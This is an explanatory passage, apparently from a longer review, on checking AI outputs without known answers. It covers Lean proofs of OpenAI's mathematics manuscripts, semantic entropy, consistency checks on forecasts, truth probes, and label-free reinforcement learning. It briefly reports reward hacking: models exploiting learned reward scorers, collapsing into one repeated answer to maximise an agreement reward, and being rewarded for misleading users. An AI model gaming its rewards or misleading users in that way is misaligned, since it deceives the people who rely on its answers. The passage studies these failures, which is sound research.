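Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C and K are constants for each m. The Lean version needs one more derivative of F, so it proves less than the paper claims. This may not affect the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order, but Lean has not confirmed the paper's sharper bound. For a second result, about pressure, the Lean code uses a different method and gets a different bound.

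Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

Both could be right, and the Lean proof would then still save reviewers a great deal of work. They can confirm that the theorem is true by reading only its formal statement and definitions. They still need to read the paper to understand the argument or use one of its intermediate results.

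### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had formalized all the results in a smaller release that summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no `sorry`.

The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the model had been given roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain faults. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre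 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November.

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. Lean would reject a proof with such an error if the translation into Lean preserved it, but a model might correct the sign while translating and leave the mistake in the manuscript.

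OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists corrections to proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean can help with the first three if the formal version matches the manuscript. If a manuscript omits a necessary hypothesis that the Lean version includes, such as the set being nonempty in the extreme value theorem, Lean will accept the formal theorem even though the printed one is false. Lean doesn't check citations, or whether a result is new or important.

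Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which were the majority. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic and saw the start of a new era for mathematics.

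Some manuscripts were too badly written for experts to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If such a result has a Lean proof, a reader can check the formal statement and accept the theorem without understanding why it holds. Otherwise, the reader has to reconstruct the argument or wait for someone else to (a later section covers human review of research).

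On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page text private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians could not yet check even what the theorem states. At a meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians were still asking for more openness.

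## Consistency checks on answers and forecasts

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement that a reader can compare with the prose. But most of what people request from language models, such as summaries, medical answers, research reports and forecasts, has no formal version. A script can still check the form of such an answer and compare several answers with one another.

### What a format check on prose can see

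Companies often make a model answer in a fixed format so that other software can read the result. Suppose a hospital wants claims about treatments, each with a source, in JSON:

```json
{
  "claim": "The treatment halves the risk of a second stroke",
  "source": "Trial report, 2021",
  "page": 14
}
```

A script can check that the record parses, all three fields are filled, and the page is a number. This record passes, but it would also pass if the model had invented the trial. Stricter checks need more information, and each still misses some errors.

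| Check | Information needed | A wrong record that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The record parses and has every field | The agreed format | One that cites an invented report |
| The report exists | A catalogue or the web | One that cites a report on another disease |
| The report is about the topic | A judgement of what it is about | One that cites a trial that found no effect |
| Page 14 supports the claim | A reading of page 14 | One that repeats a mistake in the report |

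The difference matters most for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports full of citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that links that work and lead to relevant pages can hide factual errors in these reports and give readers false confidence in them.

In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts write 100 research tasks and scored agents partly on citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's agent and 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were invented, and argues that support scores are too high if they assume every address is real. For example, if 13% of a report's addresses are invented and 94% of the others support their claims, only about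 82% of all its citations support their claims.

Checking web addresses is easy, but it can raise false alarms because a page may have disappeared since the agent read it. A rule that every paragraph needs a citation will also wrongly reject a paragraph that contains only the writer's own reasoning.

### Asking the same question ten times

If nobody can look up the right answer, a user can ask the model the same question again. A model picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and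 sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong.

Counting different wordings would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model decides whether they do.
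3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i, the simplest version of the score is

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

A fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

Suppose five of the ten answers are G12C, three are G12D and two name a different protein. Then

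SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

Ten different answers would give a score of ln 10, or about 2.30. The score would still be 1.03 if G12D were the correct answer, because it measures how spread out the answers are, not which group is right. A user who rejects every answer with a score above 1 will reject the five correct answers too.

Now suppose all ten answers are G12D. They form one group with a share of 1, so the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers also score 0, so the check accepts both sets.

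The grouping can cause false alarms. Asked when a broadcaster had launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once. The method put the full date and the year in different groups, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. Questions with several right answers also cause false alarms. A model that names a different French river each time will get a high score even if every answer is correct.

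### How well semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers gave 0.687.

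The method also worked on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, software generated questions that the claim could answer, then asked GPT-4 those questions. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not address consistent errors, which a model may make because its training data contained a common misconception, because it reasons badly in a systematic way, or because training has rewarded it for misleading the user. They still included these errors when calculating the AUROC of 0.790, so the AUROC for confabulations alone should be higher.

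That figure also limits how common the consistent errors can have been. An error with a score of 0 never looks less reliable than a correct answer and at best ties with one, which counts as half. If a share s of the errors score 0, then

AUROC ≤ (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2.

With an AUROC of 0.790, at most 42% of the errors could have been perfectly consistent, and the true share may have been much smaller.

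*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, while consistent errors stay as frequent or become more so. Methods that look for disagreement should therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. The 2024 experiments show no such decline, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 from the smallest models to the largest, but all of those models are from an older generation.

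All four types of detector tested in *Too Consistent to Detect* struggled with consistent errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal states improved detection, since different models often make different consistent errors. As with the independently written programs, this helps only when the two models do not share the mistake.

Semantic entropy has had mixed results in other comparisons. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested it on small recent models. For Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), its AUROC was 0.884 on trivia, where the model answered 64% of questions correctly, but only 0.688 on medical questions, where it answered 22% correctly. On the medical questions, the plain probability of the model's answer did just as well (0.690) without repeated sampling.

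*BEACON* (2026) reports an even lower AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy, against 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other signals. The 0.825 comes from the detector's best run on its developers' own benchmark, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Semantic entropy has no fixed accuracy, because its AUROC depends on how many of the model's wrong answers to a set of questions are consistent.

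Much of the newer work tries to reduce the computation the method needs, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the score from the model's internal states, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a statistical method to estimate it with less computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) needs only one answer and its token probabilities. On eight question sets and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample repeatedly. If that holds up, there is little reason to generate ten answers, but when a model is confident in a misconception, its wrong answer will probably pass this check too.

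### Asking related questions

A tester can learn more by asking different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used metamorphic relations to test models on tasks where people cannot supply the right answer, especially models that outperform people. They mainly chose relations that always hold, so that any violation would mean at least one answer was wrong.

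Researchers used chess as an example of a superhuman skill and tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but lowered that to 0% after the move it had recommended.

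Large failures were rare, so random search found few of them. A search that bred positions with inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many. When Leela examined eight times as many possibilities before rating a position, failures became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

In law, the researchers used the rule that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions that listed more or fewer crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. We can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision, though the rule itself comes from people's ideas about justice.

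In a second legal test, Fluri and colleagues reworded one fact in human rights cases. When they reworded the fact that mattered most to a model's prediction, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation". This check is less reliable than the one for bail, because a rewording can slightly change the meaning, which may matter in a legal case. The researchers checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the facts.

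### Two forecasts that do not add up

Consistency checks suit forecasts because the right answer does not yet exist. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bill will pass this year and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it will not. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong. The check cannot show which one, or whether both are.

Suppose the model gives a bill a 0.1 probability of passing and a 0.9 probability of failing. These add up to 1, so the check accepts them, even if every party has promised to vote for the bill and it is almost certain to pass.

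Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if the two forecasts missed a total of 1 by more than 0.2. GPT-3.5 did this on 52.6% of 175 pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. A harder check uses Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Here GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of cases, hardly better than GPT-3.5's 68.6%. The researchers then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but those for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so the instruction improved one kind of consistency without making the model consistent in general.

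Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules and measured violations in money. Someone who could sell bets at the model's prices would charge 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it does not. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar, whatever happens. The researchers use a type of market in which prices move as people trade, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, it is

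V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, V is about 0.043, well above the 0.01 threshold for a violation. For 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1, V is 0. V also gives more weight to errors when probabilities are near 0 or 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both totals are off by 0.1, but V is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second.

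### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions whose outcomes were by then known, 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The table shows the correlation across forecasters between V, which measures consistency violations, and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

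| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Both versions get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either event | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of violations gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66, for all ten checks together. But on the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more often tended to be slightly more accurate.

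The conditional check reveals more than the negation and rewording checks. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything gets a perfect score on those two but fails the conditional check, because its forecasts for one event and for a second event given the first multiply to 0.25, while its forecast for both together is 0.5. Passing the conditional check requires some idea of how events depend on each other. However, forecasts that obey the laws of probability pass all ten checks, even if they are based on a false picture of the world.

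Part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. There were few forecasters, and the researchers left out those that did worse than always answering 0.5. They also cite an earlier study by Raj and colleagues, which found almost no relation between consistency and accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions. One would expect this result on such questions, since a model can repeat a misconception consistently.

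Making a forecaster more consistent is a harder test of the link between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks related questions and replaces the answers with the consistent set that yields the guaranteed profit. It would change forecasts of 0.7 that the bill passes and 0.5 that it fails to about 0.60 and 0.40. The profit means that the two new forecasts are certain to score better in total, on a logarithmic scale, than the old ones. But the forecast the user wanted may still get worse, as it does here if the bill passes, because 0.60 then scores worse than 0.7.

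In experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the system became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Later results are more encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it tested did very well on two consistency scores. Both scores compare forecasts for outcomes of the same event, such as winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Staying consistent on these is probably easier than on combinations of separate events.

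*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) confirms that inconsistencies are easy to find but hard to correct without losing accuracy. Its method gives a model the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and asks it to revise them together. This improved both consistency and accuracy. The reasoning helps the model decide which forecasts to change. For example, if a forecast of 0.7 is based on a count of votes and a conflicting forecast of 0.5 is based on a guess, the model has a good reason to keep the 0.7.

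### Looking for truth inside a model

All these checks examine what a model writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applied the negation rule to a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A model may write something false because it imitates people's mistakes, or because training has rewarded answers that merely look right. Burns and colleagues hoped that the hidden states would still contain the truth, and that consistency would be enough to find it.

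Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the hidden states for both and subtract the average for all "Yes" or all "No" statements, to remove the effect of the last word. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns a hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ to the "No" statement, training minimises the average over all questions of

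L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time. The second term penalises that, so 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Neither term uses the correct answers.

The pair 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss does not show which side means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions, though they describe a way to choose one that in principle needs no answers.

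Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with correct answers reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. A probe trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% on unrelated tasks, which suggests that it detects something more general than positive wording.

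### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a model would be as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the loss perfectly. Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and let the probe give

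p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The first term of the loss is then (h(q) − h(q))² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.

For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are dogs birds?" has 12, so this probe answers "yes" to both with complete confidence. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible. A second theorem shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, you can change a probe's answers to any questions without changing the loss.

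The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A simple probe may be unable to count letters from hidden states, and even if one can, training may not produce it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested what the method finds in practice.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes mostly reported her opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then gave her answers for companies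 and correct answers for everything else.

The probes may have detected something slightly different from Alice's explicit opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. In either case, the probe's output did not reflect what the review expressed.

Burns argued in 2022, before the proof, that truth-like features may exist but will be few, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues, who report this argument, respond that a model trained on the internet can be expected to represent the beliefs of many people, political groups and cultures, and that each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Even if the list were short, researchers would still have to choose from it, and a consistency check can't help them because every feature on the list has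 already passed it. A few questions with known answers could help, but that would mean using reference answers.

The probes still beat the models' own answers on ordinary questions, most likely because truth was often the most prominent difference between the two statements once the effect of "Yes" and "No" was removed. Burns and colleagues found that a standard statistical method, which looks for the largest difference and ignores consistency, was right 70.1% of the time. The consistency requirement added about one percentage point. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge.

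*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworks the method to make it easier to understand and apply, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on it. The second paper describes the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The proof gives a reason to doubt that interpretation unless someone has also compared the output with known answers.

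*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method for drawing labels from a model without human examples (the next section covers training on such labels) and includes a test designed to make the method fail. The researchers imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and asked Llama 70B which poem was better without mentioning the reader's taste. The method did no better than random guessing, although anyone who knew the preference could have chosen correctly by searching for "sun".

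## Training a model on its own agreement instead of on correct answers

Semantic entropy uses disagreement among a model's answers to warn a user. A developer can also use agreement to train the model, by rewarding the answers that match most of the others. This method doesn't require known correct answers, which are expensive to collect and unavailable for unsolved problems. But training changes how often the model's answers agree, so agreement may stop being a sign of correctness.

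### Rewards that need a reference answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version, the push for answer y is

A(y) = r(y) − (average reward for the question).

If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the push is +0.75 for that answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four earn the same reward, every push is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

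Rewards are called verifiable when a fixed rule computes them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sums two such rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the format reward depends on whether the response follows the required layout. For example, if the question asks for the median of 1, 2 and 9 and the layout requires the final answer in a box, a response with 2 in the box earns both rewards.

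| Response | Format reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in a box | 1 | 1 |
| 4, in a box | 1 | 0 |
| 2, without a box | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the program marks a correct answer wrong because it looks for the answer only in the box. The same layout rule applies to every question, but the accuracy reward needs a reference answer for each one. DeepSeek's researchers had found that models learn to exploit neural networks that score their outputs, so they did not use a second network to score reasoning tasks.

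### Majority vote as the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the reference answer with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without the answers:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
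4. Training updates the model using 32 of the responses, and the process repeats with the updated model.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.6, this is about 0.68, so the vote is more reliable than a single answer. For p = 0.4, it is about 0.32, so the vote is less reliable, and training on the label will usually push the model towards the wrong answer.

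Voting helps less with real samples because they come from the same model, which tends to repeat its mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The formula gives a voting accuracy of 99% for the first half and 16% for the second, an average of about 58%, so voting would produce slightly worse labels than taking one answer at random.

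Having many possible answers can help, though. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its other responses across dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote. This pattern is common in mathematics, the subject of most of the experiments.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

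| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and on MATH-500 the 7B model did nearly as well as when it trained on the correct answers to the same test. The gains on GPQA are small. One possible reason is that GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are more likely to match each other.

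On AIME, the label (the model's most common answer) was right for only 37% of the questions when training began, but 92% of the rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. So even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned a reward of 0.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. About 87% of the model's answers were wrong at the start, so a program that gave every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When a label is wrong, every response that earns a reward is also wrong. The share of correct labels rarely rose above 50% during training, so the method rewarded wrong answers on roughly half of the questions or more.

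### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets of training questions and tested the model on other questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three collections of mathematics problems. At its best, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on all three, and on two of them it matched a version trained with correct answers.

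On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training with correct answers kept improving the model. There was no warning in the reward, which jumped to its maximum just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier collections when training ran longer.

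A model can earn the highest possible reward by answering "1" to every question, because all its responses then agree and each earns 1. Each response also has exactly the average reward, so A(y) = 0 and nothing pushes the model back towards solving the problems. A user who then measured semantic entropy would get a score of 0, which would wrongly suggest that every answer was reliable.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they located using correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. The second was to take all the labels from the original model, so that the model in training could not change them. This gave similar accuracy without the instability. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. They could identify these problems without correct answers, by how strongly the model's answers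 agreed.

Fixed labels prevent the model from learning to give the same answer to every question, but they keep any mistakes in the original vote. Training on easy questions reduces these mistakes by leaving out the problems the model most needs help with. Only early stopping adds information about which answers are correct, and the researchers needed surprisingly little of that information.

Later papers describe the same weakness and propose further remedies:

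- *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a different view of the data or from a source separate from the current model.
- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the vote for discarding everything except the most common answer.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out some answers.
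- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an outside tool check answers, so that a wrong but popular answer doesn't gain votes in every round.

The first three methods use the model's own answers more carefully, which helps when its mistakes vary from sample to sample. A tool can correct a mistake that every sample shares. If all 64 responses contain the same multiplication error, a calculator will expose it. But if the model has set up the wrong equation, the calculator will confirm the arithmetic even though the solution is wrong. As late as November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that no formal framework described when a model's own labels are reliable.

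### Confidence as the reward

A developer can also reward confidence, which does not require comparing final answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents a method called Intuitor that does this. At each step, Intuitor measures how far the probabilities of the possible next tokens are from being equal. With V possible tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_V, the measure for one step is

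−(1/V) × (ln(Vp₁) + ln(Vp₂) + … + ln(Vp_V)).

With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.51. The score is the same whichever token is correct. Training compares the confidence scores of several responses to one question and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

*Co-rewarding* reports that training on rewards of this kind often works at first and then collapses, because the model finds a trivial way to score well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined papers that claim better reasoning after reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Otherwise, training may only have made up for a poor prompt.

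### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave label-free methods an even harder comparison. They took Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training, and trained it with a series of increasingly useless rewards.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
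| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Training with majority voting added 5.7 points more than training with random rewards, and training with correct answers added 7.7 points more. Most of the gain over no training did not depend on whether the reward contained any information about mathematics, which is why majority voting looks almost as good as correct answers when both are compared with no training.

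Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, however, improved little or became worse with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also ran the method from *TTRL* on several models and found that, with few exceptions, only the Qwen models gained. Zuo and colleagues then added more models to *TTRL*. Six Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models gained between 1.3 and 17.7 points on MATH-500, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen, although it is usually smaller for other models.

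The researchers traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math 7B writing Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to guess the result. Of its original responses, 65% included code. It was right in 60.9% of those responses and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%.

They then induced the habit without training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model is bad at reasoning in code. The initial score also changed with prompts unrelated to mathematics. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one meaningless prompt raised it by 19.4 points.

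### How a coin toss can change a model

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards would push a model equally in all directions and cancel out if not for clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with a limit of 20%.

Clipping gives a token with a probability of 0.5 a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6. If random rewards move the probability outside that range, the average update pushes it back, down from above 0.6 or up from below 0.4. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the range is 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the upward push can occur, and tokens that the model already favours become even more likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, by chance.

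Wu and colleagues agree about clipping but think it mainly brings out memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math 7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2% on a set of problems released after the model, so much of MATH-500 was evidently in its training data.

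To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved steadily when trained with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When correct answers earned the lowest rewards, the model's performance collapsed. Shao and colleagues had found something similar on AIME 2025, which is also newer than the models they tested. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

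These results suggest that memorisation explains much of the effect on MATH-500, but perhaps not all of it. Forcing the model to write Python improved its answers, which memorisation alone doesn't obviously explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly affect how varied a model's outputs are. It states that its training questions did not overlap with Qwen's, but this doesn't rule out that Qwen had already seen the test questions.

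*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the input also matters. It reports that an OLMo model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, still lists three competing explanations: clipping that strengthens existing habits, memorised test questions, and the general strength of the model. It calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a genuine improvement in capability. To judge a label-free method, having a control matters more than knowing the cause of the gains. A test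 on new questions, with several model families and a random reward for comparison, would address most of these doubts.

### Labels that predict one another

The strongest evidence for training without labels comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose test with poems about the sun appeared in the previous section. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

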